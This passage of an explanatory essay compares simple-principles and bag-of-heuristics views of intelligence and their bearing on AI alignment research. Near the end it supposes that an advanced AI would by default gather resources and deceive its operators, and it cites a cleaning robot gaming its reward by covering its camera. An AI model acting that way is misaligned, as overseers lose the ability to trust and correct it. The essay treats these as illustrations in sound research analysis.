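# Simple principles or a bag of heuristics: how views of intelligence shape AI alignment strategy

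## What do the two views claim?

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Alignment researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and this affects which research they think is worth doing. Some hold the simple-principles view and expect a compact theory or algorithm to account for most of what makes a system intelligent. If they are right, researchers can hope to write the theory down, reason about it, and perhaps prove things about machines that nobody has built yet. Others hold the bag-of-heuristics view and expect intelligent behaviour to come from a great many heuristics, rules of thumb that give useful answers on some range of inputs and may fail outside it. They think the combined rules have no compact description, so researchers have to study actual systems piece by piece.

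### Networks, training and language models

Nearly all current AI consists of neural networks, so both views have to fit them. A neural network is a very large arithmetical formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. A training program runs the formula on an example and measures the error with a score called the loss. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After very many such steps, the formula gives good answers. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of text.

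Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a complete working example in 200 lines of code. The program learns from a list of 32,000 first names and predicts them one letter at a time. If the network gives the correct next letter a probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p*. With 27 symbols to choose from (the alphabet plus a marker for the start and end of a name), random guessing gives a loss of −ln(1/27), about 3.3. After 1,000 training steps, the loss falls to about 2.37, equivalent to giving the correct letter a probability of about 9%, compared with 4% for guessing. By then the network, which has 4,192 weights, produces invented names such as "karia" and "vialan".

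Commercial systems involve much more than Karpathy's short file. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the first stage and from extra computation while the system is in use. Karpathy nevertheless holds that his file contains the whole algorithm of a basic language model, and that the rest only makes it more efficient.

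### Momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave the dispute its best-known form. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* records that in September 2018 he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for the belief that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists calculate an object's momentum by multiplying its mass by its velocity, and they can prove theorems about the result. Biologists need the concept of fitness but have nothing comparable for it. An organism's fitness depends on its whole body, its whole genome and its environment, so a full equation for it would amount to a full description of all three.

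Ngo put himself on the fitness side. He thought that people on the momentum side would naturally hold several beliefs common among those around him, such as that an ideal theory of decision-making exists, or that there is one correct degree of confidence to have given a body of evidence, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. He did not count brute-force constructions such as AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, as the simple theory in question.

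A conversation about ethics prompted the essay. Ngo said that evolution gave people a jumble of moral intuitions, and that he could accept some contradictions among them. A friend objected that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) and adopting it as an axiom. Ngo thought moral preferences were closer to tastes in food. The friend then argued that such a contradiction would wreck the thinking of a much larger and more intelligent brain, and Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might be as oddly modular as people are.

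He was stating his position more than defending it. His main evidence was that human minds, animal minds and neural networks all look messy. He granted that people cope with many domains that evolution never prepared them for, which counts in favour of a general principle, but replied that an animal can also thrive in a new environment without fitness becoming any easier to formalise. This reply shows that a general intelligence could be messy, but gives no reason to expect that it would be.

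Advocates of the simple-principles view also have an answer to the observation that real minds are messy. In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate, distinguishes laws of thought from tools for thinking. He complains that critics hear the claim of a universal law as an order to throw away every other tool, as if knowing Euclidean geometry were enough to find the shortest way through any maze. The geometry holds in every maze, but people still need other methods to find their way out. Similarly, a law of thought sets a standard for messy reasoners, so their existence does not refute it.

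Ngo's essay drew criticism, some of it from the people whose mindset he had meant to describe, and the wiki page notes that the parties disagree even about what they disagree about. By 2020 he preferred a revised version that separated two claims. The first is about how lawlike the best description of how intelligence works will turn out to be. Electricity is his example of a lawlike case, because one can relate voltage, current and resistance exactly without knowing that electricity is a flow of electrons. The second claim, for which he kept the name "realism about rationality", is that intelligence remains well defined in the limit, so that "perfect rationality" means something. This claim is to be judged by the best understanding of intelligence that anyone will ever reach, rather than by today's theories.

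Fitness is again a useful comparison. The ordinary concept works well, and biologists have mathematics that connects it with the frequency of genes, but it is unclear whether a perfectly fit organism would live forever or have arbitrarily many offspring. Ngo doubts that such extreme cases make sense, and suspects that perfect rationality doesn't either. One system can still be more intelligent than another even if there is no maximum intelligence. This matters considerably for research, because mathematicians who study ideal agents are largely studying perfect rationality. If Ngo is right about it, even a lawlike theory of intelligence would have to come from studying real minds and real networks.

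Ngo has never ruled out such a theory. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview with Filan, he compared intelligence with energy, which people harnessed on a vast scale in the industrial revolution before they had a precise concept of it. He also explained why heuristics might not be enough. A system can memorise them for a narrow domain, but with long time horizons, many different environments or very little data, it needs something that gets "more out of less". Still, he saw no deep divide between heuristics and explicit reasoning, since explicit reasoning may itself be a special kind of pattern matching.

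### A bag of heuristics

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* states the opposite view most bluntly. Sodium, a pseudonymous author, posted it on the forum LessWrong in October 2024 as a deliberately strong version of the idea. Sodium defines a heuristic as a simple, local, understandable function that a network has learned from its training data. One might add to the evidence for "dog" whenever the network has detected both dog ears and a dog's snout. Another might look up "Michael Jordan" and return "professional basketball player". In Sodium's account, each layer of a network contains many heuristics, whose outputs feed the next layer, and the network handles unfamiliar input by combining heuristics in ways that never occurred in training.

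"All there is" means that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of what networks compute. The post's full title adds that a bag of heuristics is "all you need", meaning that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them would be enough to reach and surpass artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks. Sodium is less sure of this second claim. Both claims are compatible with networks planning or searching, but the planning would itself consist of heuristics, perhaps between a thousand and a million of them in a single run of the network.

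Sodium admits the main weakness, which is that the hypothesis is compatible with every possible finding, because any computation can be broken down into heuristics if the bag is large enough. The evidence is also biased, because researchers can find simple rules inside a network more easily than complicated structures. In defence, Sodium says the hypothesis includes a claim that could prove false, which is that people will be able to understand the heuristics and how they fit together. A commenter under *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* objected that this claim does not follow from the rest of the hypothesis, since a computer is not easy to understand even though the logic gates it is made of are. The commenter suggested restrictions that would give the hypothesis some content, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others below it. Sodium agreed that restrictions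 would make the claim stronger, but wanted more experiments before committing to any. The objection seems right, and without some such restriction the hypothesis offers little to test.

The same comments also discussed shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the text that language models learn from, while a shift of one is the simplest to undo. A system that has only memorised rules should therefore do best at 13, and a system with a general procedure should do best at one. OpenAI's GPT-4 did better at 13 than its scores at neighbouring shifts would suggest, and much better at one than memorisation would predict. One commenter concluded that the model runs a general algorithm alongside its heuristics. Sodium replied that small rules that each move a letter by one place, together with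 a limited ability to chain them, would give the same result. Their disagreement is partly about the word "algorithm". The more substantive question is whether the chain of small rules has one short description that covers every shift.

### What exactly is simple?

Arguments on this subject often go wrong because the two sides are describing different things. They may be describing the learner, which is the training procedure, the learned system, which is the network of weights that the learner produces, or the goals, if any, that the learned system pursues. Either view can be true of one of these and false of another.

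The learner's code is short. Karpathy's teaching example takes 200 lines. In *nanochat*, the software developer Simon Willison reported that Karpathy's fuller project of that name covers everything from training to a web page for chatting in about 8,000 lines. That code produces a small model with about 561 million weights. Meta's language model Llama 70B has 70 billion weights, each stored as a two-byte number, so its file takes up 140 gigabytes (Willison, 2023). The largest models have several times as many weights.

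File size is a crude measure, though. Anyone with the code, the data and the random starting numbers could in principle produce the same weights again, so most of the information in the file must come from the data. The neuroscientists Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make this point central to *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them. No principle of intelligence implies these facts, so people have to learn them from the world, along with a great many others like them.

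Lillicrap and Kording contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe can be played in 255,168 ways, yet a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go. Any short list of rules leaves out others that would improve play a good deal, which helps explain why instructional books have largely failed to distil the game. Networks that recognise everyday images seem to be closer to Go. Researchers could not readily compress them below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not understand the compressed versions either. Writing in 2019, Lillicrap and Kording left open that somebody might find a better language for describing networks. They concluded that for the time being scientists understand how a network learns far better than they understand the trained network, and that neuroscientists should likewise study how brains learn.

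The learned system could still have a simple core. Those 140 gigabytes could contain a compact method of reasoning along with an enormous store of facts about balloons and everything else, or they could contain millions of rules with no core at all. The size of the file doesn't show which is true.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), consistently holds the first view of the learner and the second of the learned system. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in their own knowledge of the domain, which helped for a while, but general methods with more computing power then overtook their systems. Sutton recommends search and learning, which are simple and general. Yet he calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex"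 and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. The two opinions support each other because the world's complexity is endless, so people cannot write it in by hand and need a simple method that will find it. The success of short training programs is therefore evidence for simple principles in the learner, but only weak evidence about what the learner produces.

A system's goal can be simple even if its method of pursuing it is not. A Go program may aim only to win the game, yet choose its moves in a way too complex to set out in a book. A system could also use a simple planning algorithm to pursue a long, untidy list of goals. A neural network may also come to pursue a different goal from the one its designers scored it on. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whom Sodium quotes, wrote around 2020 that systems trained by reinforcement learning looked like a "grab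 bag of heuristics" that correlate with high reward. He expected the heuristics to become more general in more powerful systems, but did not expect those systems to divide neatly into an objective, a model of the world and a search procedure. If he is right, researchers may have trouble locating a goal inside a network, let alone describing it.

### One capacity or many

Three researchers at the University of Copenhagen divide the field along a slightly different line. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call someone a realist who takes intelligence to be a single universal capacity that science can discover and on which one can rank different systems. A pluralist takes it to be many capacities, each bound up with a particular kind of agent in a particular environment, with no common scale. Few researchers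 announce a position, so the three offer a rubric for inferring it from how people work and what they conclude. These are the rows that matter most for alignment:

| | Realist | Mixed | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Combines scores from many domains into one | Scores domains separately but still ranks overall | Tests each domain on its own and refuses to combine |
| Comparisons | "X is more intelligent than Y" | Compares systems at a named task | Rejects the comparison as a category error |
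| Scaling laws (formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or computing power) | Signs of convergence on general intelligence | Progress, with gaps | Better performance on particular benchmarks |
| Failures | Engineering problems that more data or scale will fix | Some fixable, some fundamental | Signs of a basic mismatch with human thinking |
| Main risks | AGI, to be met with universal alignment principles | Both long-term and present dangers | Present harms in particular settings |

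Their central claim is that the two camps interpret the same results differently. They contrast a 2023 paper by Bubeck and colleagues, who saw early signs of general intelligence in GPT-4, with a sceptical 2021 paper by Melanie Mitchell. This example is weaker than it looks, because Mitchell was writing about earlier systems. The dispute over abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow is a better example. Some researchers take the jumps as real changes in what the model can do, while others attribute them to tests with a pass mark, which can make steady improvement look abrupt. Whatever their philosophy, researchers can test this part of the disagreement by rescoring the same answers with a finer measure and checking whether the jump remains.

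Oldenburg and colleagues find that realists worry chiefly about a superintelligent agent that has coherent goals and is competent in every domain. Realists therefore look for alignment methods that would work everywhere, and lean towards regulating AI by how capable it is. Pluralists give priority to harms such as bias in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation, and want rules for each application. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that many people worry about both kinds of risk. The link between a person's view of intelligence and the risks they worry about is only a tendency, because a messy system can still be dangerous. Sodium points out that heuristics can approximate any function as closely as one likes, so any high-level behaviour could arise from them.

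Whether intelligence is one capacity or many is also a separate question from whether it is simple or messy. Desert ants find their way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction of each stretch they walk. The method suits their environment but would work badly in a forest, which is why Oldenburg and colleagues count it as evidence for pluralism. The algorithm is also very simple, since it only adds up the stretches as vectors and reverses the total. Pluralists can accept one neat formula for the ant and another for human planning, and deny only that one framework covers both. Sodium's hypothesis describes the reverse, a single system that could do everything people can do but whose workings have no short explanation.

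## Does theory favour a simple core?

The simple-principles view draws on mathematics, much of it older than modern neural networks. Some of this work defines an ideally intelligent agent in a single line. Other results are meant to show that capable agents, or the networks that developers train, will come to resemble something equally compact. All of this work concerns idealised objects, so its relevance depends heavily on how much of it still holds for a real system with limited memory and time.

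### An ideal agent in one line

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, into a formula for prediction. Consider the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone expects 10 next, on the rule that the *k*th number is 2*k*. The rule 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits all four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Solomonoff's method keeps both rules, along with every other computer program whose output begins with the data, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). Each extra bit halves the weight, so if the program for the longer rule needs 20 more bits, it starts with about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. As new data arrive, the method discards programs that predicted wrongly and combines the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights.

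The Kolmogorov complexity of some data, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a deterministic program generates a sequence of bits, Solomonoff's method makes a number of mistakes on it that is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's K.

Solomonoff induction only predicts. Marcus Hutter extended it to action in 2000 with AIXI, an ideal agent that repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Before each action, AIXI considers every possible course of events for the rest of its lifetime. It weights each by the programs that fit everything observed so far and would produce that course of events, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

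In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter used the same ingredients to define a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the score of the agent π, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. An environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. The sum Σ runs over all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π,μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

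Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in the rest. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher, since it picks up simple regularities almost everywhere. AIXI gets the highest possible score.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) noted that the formula *z* → *z*² + *c* produces endlessly intricate fractals when repeated, and he saw no reason why ideal rational behaviour should not have a similarly short description. But he also wrote that a model of human intelligence would probably be messy. Hutter's AIXI is therefore evidence that the ideal is simple, but he did not offer it as a description of real minds.

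The standard objection is that nobody can run it, because no program can compute K in general. Doing so would require knowing which programs eventually stop. Hutter reports that a scaled-down version learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man without being told the rules. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter and Legg co-wrote, acknowledges that computing power must grow very rapidly for brute-force approximations to improve steadily. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not specify how to build an engine.

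Ngo's reason for leaving AIXI out goes further. He does not count physics as a simple yet powerful description of biology, although every organism obeys it. Similarly, "try every program" covers every intelligent act without explaining how anything with limited computing power performs one. Genewein and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that training a large network to predict internet text can be seen as a feasible approximation to Solomonoff's method, though they call the case for this neither complete nor conclusive.

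Another, less familiar weakness of AIXI is that it relies on program length, which depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs the program. Changing the machine matters little for prediction, since it adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, but it can be disastrous for an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable way of behaving, however stupid, there is a machine on which AIXI starts out almost certain that departing from that behaviour will bring zero reward forever.

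Suppose AIXI puts 99% on that hypothesis and rewards run from 0 to 1. It then expects at most about 0.01 from departing from the prescribed behaviour, so it conforms as long as it expects more from conforming. While it conforms, it never sees evidence against the hypothesis. Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg–Hutter score is "entirely subjective". *Universal Intelligence* had already conceded that a change of machine can reorder agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. Whether AIXI behaves sensibly therefore depends partly on the choice of machine, which the one-line formula leaves open.

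AIXI also considers only computable worlds, and because AIXI itself is not computable, these exclude any world that contains it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that two AIXI agents that meet therefore cannot model each other correctly. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension of the theory addresses this problem.

### Money pumps and utility functions

Decision theorists reach a compact description by a different route. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences among gambles. If an agent's preferences meet four conditions, every outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The agent must be able to rank any two options (completeness), and its preferences must not run in circles (transitivity). The other two conditions, continuity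 and independence, concern how preferences behave when gambles are mixed. Results of this kind are called coherence theorems.

The usual argument for the conditions is that an agent who breaks them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay $1 to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with a cherry and $100. A trader sells it a banana for the cherry and $1, then an apple for the banana and $1, then the cherry for the apple and $1. The agent has its cherry back, but only $97. After 33 rounds it has the cherry and $1. No set of utilities fits these preferences, because the apple's would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the cherry's, and the cherry's higher than the apple's.

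*Absolutist AI* (2023) lists Yudkowsky among those who have discussed applying this reasoning to AI. A sufficiently advanced agent would notice that it was open to such losses and change, so it would end up maximising expected utility. If this is right, people could predict a good deal about a superintelligent system from its beliefs and utility function, without knowing anything about its internal workings.

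Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the theorems rule out no behaviour. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function over complete histories that equals 1 if the robot makes exactly those twitches and 0 if it does anything else. Similarly, the agent with the cherry may value the experience of going round in circles. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that expected utility applied to whole histories can trivially describe any behaviour. So a coherence theorem on its own gives no reason to expect an AI to pursue goals in the world.

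Shah's trick fails once we fix what the utility function can depend on. Suppose an agent cares only about fruit, and more is better. On Monday apples cost $1 and pears $2, and it spends $5 on one apple and two pears, although two apples and one pear would have cost $4. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it spends $5 on two apples and one pear, although Monday's basket would have cost $4. No utility function over baskets of fruit can explain both purchases. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat gives the exact condition under which a utility function can explain such choices. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) builds on this theorem and proposes applying it to the choices of AI models, so that their coherence can be measured. But the assumption that the agent cares only about fruit doesn't come from the theorem, and the corresponding assumption about an AI has to come from evidence about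 how training shapes goals.

The money-pump argument is also weaker as a case for complete preferences than as a case against circular ones. An agent might have no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, whether or not the Rome trip costs an extra $10. If careless, it could swap Rome for Oslo, then Oslo for the more expensive Rome trip, and end up $10 worse off. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes Petersen's formal choice rule, which protects agents with incomplete preferences from every such pump. An agent could therefore be very capable and avoid these losses without having a single utility function.

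### One structure for general planning

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis makes the most ambitious claim for a simple core, that all general intelligence has the same structure. He begins with two analogies from mathematics. The first shows that a powerful capacity can be all-or-nothing, since a system for manipulating symbols either is Turing-complete (able to carry out any computation given enough time and memory) or is not, and the requirements are modest. The second shows that there can be only one correct way to do something, since a few reasonable demands on how to reason under uncertainty lead only to the axioms of probability theory.

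Ruthenis then argues that general planning is like this. An agent lives in a world much larger than its mind, so it has to summarise. It can do so because the world has regularities at many levels. A ball, for example, follows different rules from its atoms, and a market follows different rules from a trader. Nobody can know in advance what the next level will be like, so a general agent must be able to model any kind of object and use that model to pursue any goal. People can do this, and he infers that any other general agent must do it in the same sense. On his account, such an agent still has heuristics, but a central process generates them and controls when the agent relies on them.

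Ruthenis has a good argument that general agents share an ability, but his analogies don't show that they share a mechanism, so he needs a further argument for that. Turing-complete systems can all compute the same things, yet their inner workings can have almost nothing in common. They include ordinary processors, grids of cells that switch on and off by local rules, and systems that only rewrite strings of text. We can infer very little about how a system works, or how fast it runs, from the fact that it is Turing-complete. Probability theory likewise specifies which beliefs are consistent with each other but not how to calculate them, which is usually the hard part. The human brain may supply some evidence of a shared mechanism, but that is a question for neuroscience.

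Ruthenis also applied his theory to language models. A model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 can work out 3 + vulpnftj, though it has surely never seen that variable before. He explained this with a tree of learned modules that have blanks to fill in, ranging from "name of a variable" up to "do mathematical reasoning". He held that language models had no general core and that systems without one would be useless for real intellectual progress. According to Genewein and colleagues, OpenAI's systems have since constructed a proof that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, and have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. This is a problem for his argument as he made it, because either such systems have acquired a general core or a large tree of modules can do much more original work than he thought.

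### Which functions do networks prefer?

The arguments so far are about agents in general, but work on simplicity bias is about neural networks and includes experiments. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied functions that take seven bits and return one, which have 128 possible inputs. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. Since each test input can have either output, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit the training half perfectly, and nearly all of them do no better than chance on the test half. Yet when the true function was simple, the networks usually came close to it.

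To find out why, they filled networks with random weights 100 million times, without training, and recorded which function each one computed. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. Any given simple function came up far more often than any given complex one. A function's probability fell roughly by half for each extra bit of complexity, as in Solomonoff's weighting. This almost exactly offset the number of functions, which doubles with each extra bit.

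They then weakened the preference by drawing the random weights from a wider range. Even the weakened networks produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more often than average, but after training they did much worse on simple targets. Both kinds of network failed on very complex targets. This is good evidence that the preference causes the success, since changing one changed the other. But the networks were small, and the functions were tiny compared with anything a language model learns. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) found a related preference in transformers, the type of network behind language models. After training on tasks of varying complexity, the transformers picked the simplest hypothesis sufficient for the examples in their input.

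Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a geometric explanation. Many settings of a neural network's weights give the same function. The theory uses a number λ, the learning coefficient, to measure how large a region of weights around the best settings does almost equally well. A smaller λ means a larger region. In an ordinary statistical model λ is half the number of parameters, so twice λ can be read as a count of the parameters that matter. For example, if a model multiplies its input by *a* × *b* and the correct output is always zero, every setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 is perfect. Here λ is ½, rather than the 1 of an ordinary two-parameter model, as though the model had one parameter.

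For *n* examples, an idealised learner that weighs all settings by Bayes' rule prefers the region of weights with the lowest value of roughly

*n* × (average loss) + λ log *n*

Suppose one solution has an average loss 0.001 lower than another's and a λ 10 higher. With 1,000 examples, its advantage in fit is 1 and its complexity penalty is 69, so the learner favours the simpler solution. With a million examples, the advantage in fit grows to 1,000 while the penalty only doubles to 138, so the learner favours the more complex one.

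Some of the programs in Solomonoff's sum themselves carry out Bayesian learning with a fixed model. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) uses this to prove that the code length his method assigns to the data is at most the expression above, plus smaller terms and a constant for describing the model. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that, for networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store weights with fixed precision, the smallest total weight needed to compute a function grows in step with K/log K. Developers routinely penalise large weights in training, which in effect also penalises long programs. But Musat's link to Solomonoff's weighting holds only for the best possible solution, which ordinary training is not guaranteed to find.

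Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, think that the word "simplicity" is being used for two different things. In classical theory, it describes a whole class of models, and there is a theorem that if the class is limited enough, low error on the training data probably means low error on new data from the same source. Modern networks can express so many functions that this theorem no longer puts a useful limit on their error. In explanations based on simplicity bias, "simplicity" describes the single function that the network learns, and no theorem connects that with success on new data. The connection depends on the true function being simple too. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, networks failed on complex targets, which supports this, and Mingard and colleagues themselves give structured data half the credit for networks' success on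 new data.

Even if training does favour simple functions, people may not be able to understand the result. A low K means that some short program gives the same outputs, but people may be unable to find that program, or to follow it once found, as Hutter's fractal formula illustrates. The network may also be organised differently from the program. Mingard and colleagues measured only a list of outputs, and a network can produce a simple list through complicated computation. The simplest function that predicts human writing may still take billions of bits to describe. Simplicity also depends on the language of description. Bennett (2025), in *How to Build Conscious Machines*, argues that with a suitable interpreter every policy can take an equally simple form. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) asks whether what is simple for a network, which works with continuous quantities, is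 also simple in symbols.

Simplicity bias may even help to produce a bag of heuristics. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work by Nakkiran and colleagues in which networks first learned something close to a linear rule, then kept it while learning more complicated functions. A crude rule that works on most examples is simple, so a learner biased towards simplicity will tend to find it early.

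### The case for mess

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible worlds. Suppose two inputs remain unseen and each has the label 0 or 1. There are four ways to label them, and any guess gets half the labels right on average across the four. The same holds for any number of unseen inputs. This rules out only a learner without assumptions. It doesn't refute general intelligence, as some people think it does, because we live in one particular world rather than an average of all possible ones. Solomonoff's weighting is one assumption a learner can make, and it suits a world whose regularities have short descriptions.

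Computing power is a more serious difficulty. In the classical picture, the agent must update its beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large space of futures, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls a serious drawback. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, argued in his theory of bounded rationality that real decision-makers cannot find the best option, so they search until they find one that is good enough. How well this works depends on how their shortcuts fit their surroundings, so a theory of ideal decision-makers leaves out much of what makes real ones succeed.

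The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that shortcuts can predict better than methods that use more information. Someone using one of them, "take the best", to decide which of two cities is larger checks clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city is a capital, and stops at the first clue that separates them. In 1999 he and his colleagues Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein compared this shortcut with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, on 20 real-world tasks. Regression was more accurate on the data used to fit it, with 77% correct against 75%. On new cases take-the-best was more accurate, with 71% against 68%, although it used only 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7. With little data, regression had partly fitted chance patterns in the sample.

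This result supports both sides. The successful method is a narrow rule, as the bag-of-heuristics view would predict. But it succeeds because of a general principle, that flexible models need more data, which also implies that its advantage will shrink as data accumulate. Language models train on trillions of words, so Gigerenzer's finding applies less to them than to people who have to judge from a handful of cases.

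Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argues against an all-purpose algorithm in a 2022 exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker accepts that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but he compares a general score to a magazine's overall rating of a car, which an engineer cannot use to understand engines. He also compares "superintelligence" to "superpower". Machines can fly and see X-rays, using a different technology for each, but no single physiology gives Superman all his abilities. Pinker would rather study particular mechanisms, such as search and pattern-matching, than combine them into one quantity.

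Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about a device that plays music, keeps a calendar and does difficult sums, yet a general-purpose computer does all three. This is a good answer to the claim that such different abilities cannot share a mechanism. But part of Pinker's argument survives, because a computer needs a separate program for each job, and together the programs are vastly more complicated than the processor. Pinker also held that AI's successes came from engineering aimed at each problem. As a claim about learners, that is less convincing now that developers use much the same training methods for prose, mathematics and software. The trained systems could still be as varied internally as he supposes.

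### Principles for a bounded reasoner

If limited computing power is the main trouble with ideal theories, researchers can look for principles that take it into account. The best-known attempt is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2016. It addresses a gap in probability theory. Under that theory, a reasoner who accepts the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of everything that follows from them, which is impossible for any real reasoner. Yet someone without the time to calculate the quadrillionth digit of π can still sensibly assign a 10% chance that it is a 7.

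Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is proved, and its price serves as the reasoner's probability. Traders are reasonably fast programs that can use any strategy. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This weakens the money-pump standard, because the reasoner has to withstand only traders with limited computing power.

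They proved that a program can meet the standard. Each day it considers a growing list of traders and sets prices at which they cannot make a combined profit, whatever turns out to be true. This requirement alone ensures that the prices settle down and, in the limit, obey the laws of probability. It also ensures that, if no fast method can predict the digits of π, the program learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10% long before it could calculate the actual digits.

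Ngo groups logical induction with the study of perfect rationality. A critic from agent foundations (mathematical research on what rational agents are) replied that logical induction does the opposite, because it defines rationality by how a reasoner improves rather than by an ideal endpoint. The objection has merit, and logical induction is the strongest evidence here that a compact principle can apply to reasoners who are not omniscient. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its theorems cover beliefs rather than actions and set no practical limit on how long good behaviour may take to appear. Nobody has shown that a trained network does anything similar.

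Legg and Hutter's definition and the coherence theorems also place no restriction on how an agent works inside, and better theorems of this sort would not change that. For any finite lifetime, a table listing the right action after every possible history would behave exactly as AIXI does. The table would be too large to store, because with ten possible observations at each step, a lifetime of 20 steps already needs about 10²⁰ rows. A real system therefore has to compress, but the theorems permit a compact core, a mass of rules or a mixture. Researchers have to examine the insides of trained networks to find out which one training produces.

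## Which alignment agendas rely on simple principles?

In 2017 the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor described a long-running disagreement about which kind of AI to work on. Paul Christiano, who later led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, wanted to align "messy" AGI, which developers find by training a network or by brute-force search. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wanted to develop "principled" AGI from theories similar to Bayesian probability. Taylor used "MIRI" as shorthand for Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, and confirmed with Soares that some of his main intuitions were similar to those she listed.

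### Messy or principled AI

The two sides largely agreed about the danger. Both thought a highly intelligent agent could have a silly goal, and by default would gather resources and deceive its operators. Both also believed in patch resistance, the idea that fixing one failure usually leaves its cause in place. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward whenever its camera detects no dirt, and it learns to cover the camera. If the designers add a penalty for that, it may learn to face the wall instead.

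MIRI's remedy was what Taylor calls cognitive reductions. When a question seems hopelessly confusing, one asks which algorithm in the brain would produce the confusion. Taylor's example is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's treatment of free will. Roughly, a mind that chooses by imagining several actions and comparing their results has to treat each action as possible until it has chosen, so it will feel free even if physics already determines the choice. A fairly simple process underlies what looked like a messy, subjective problem.

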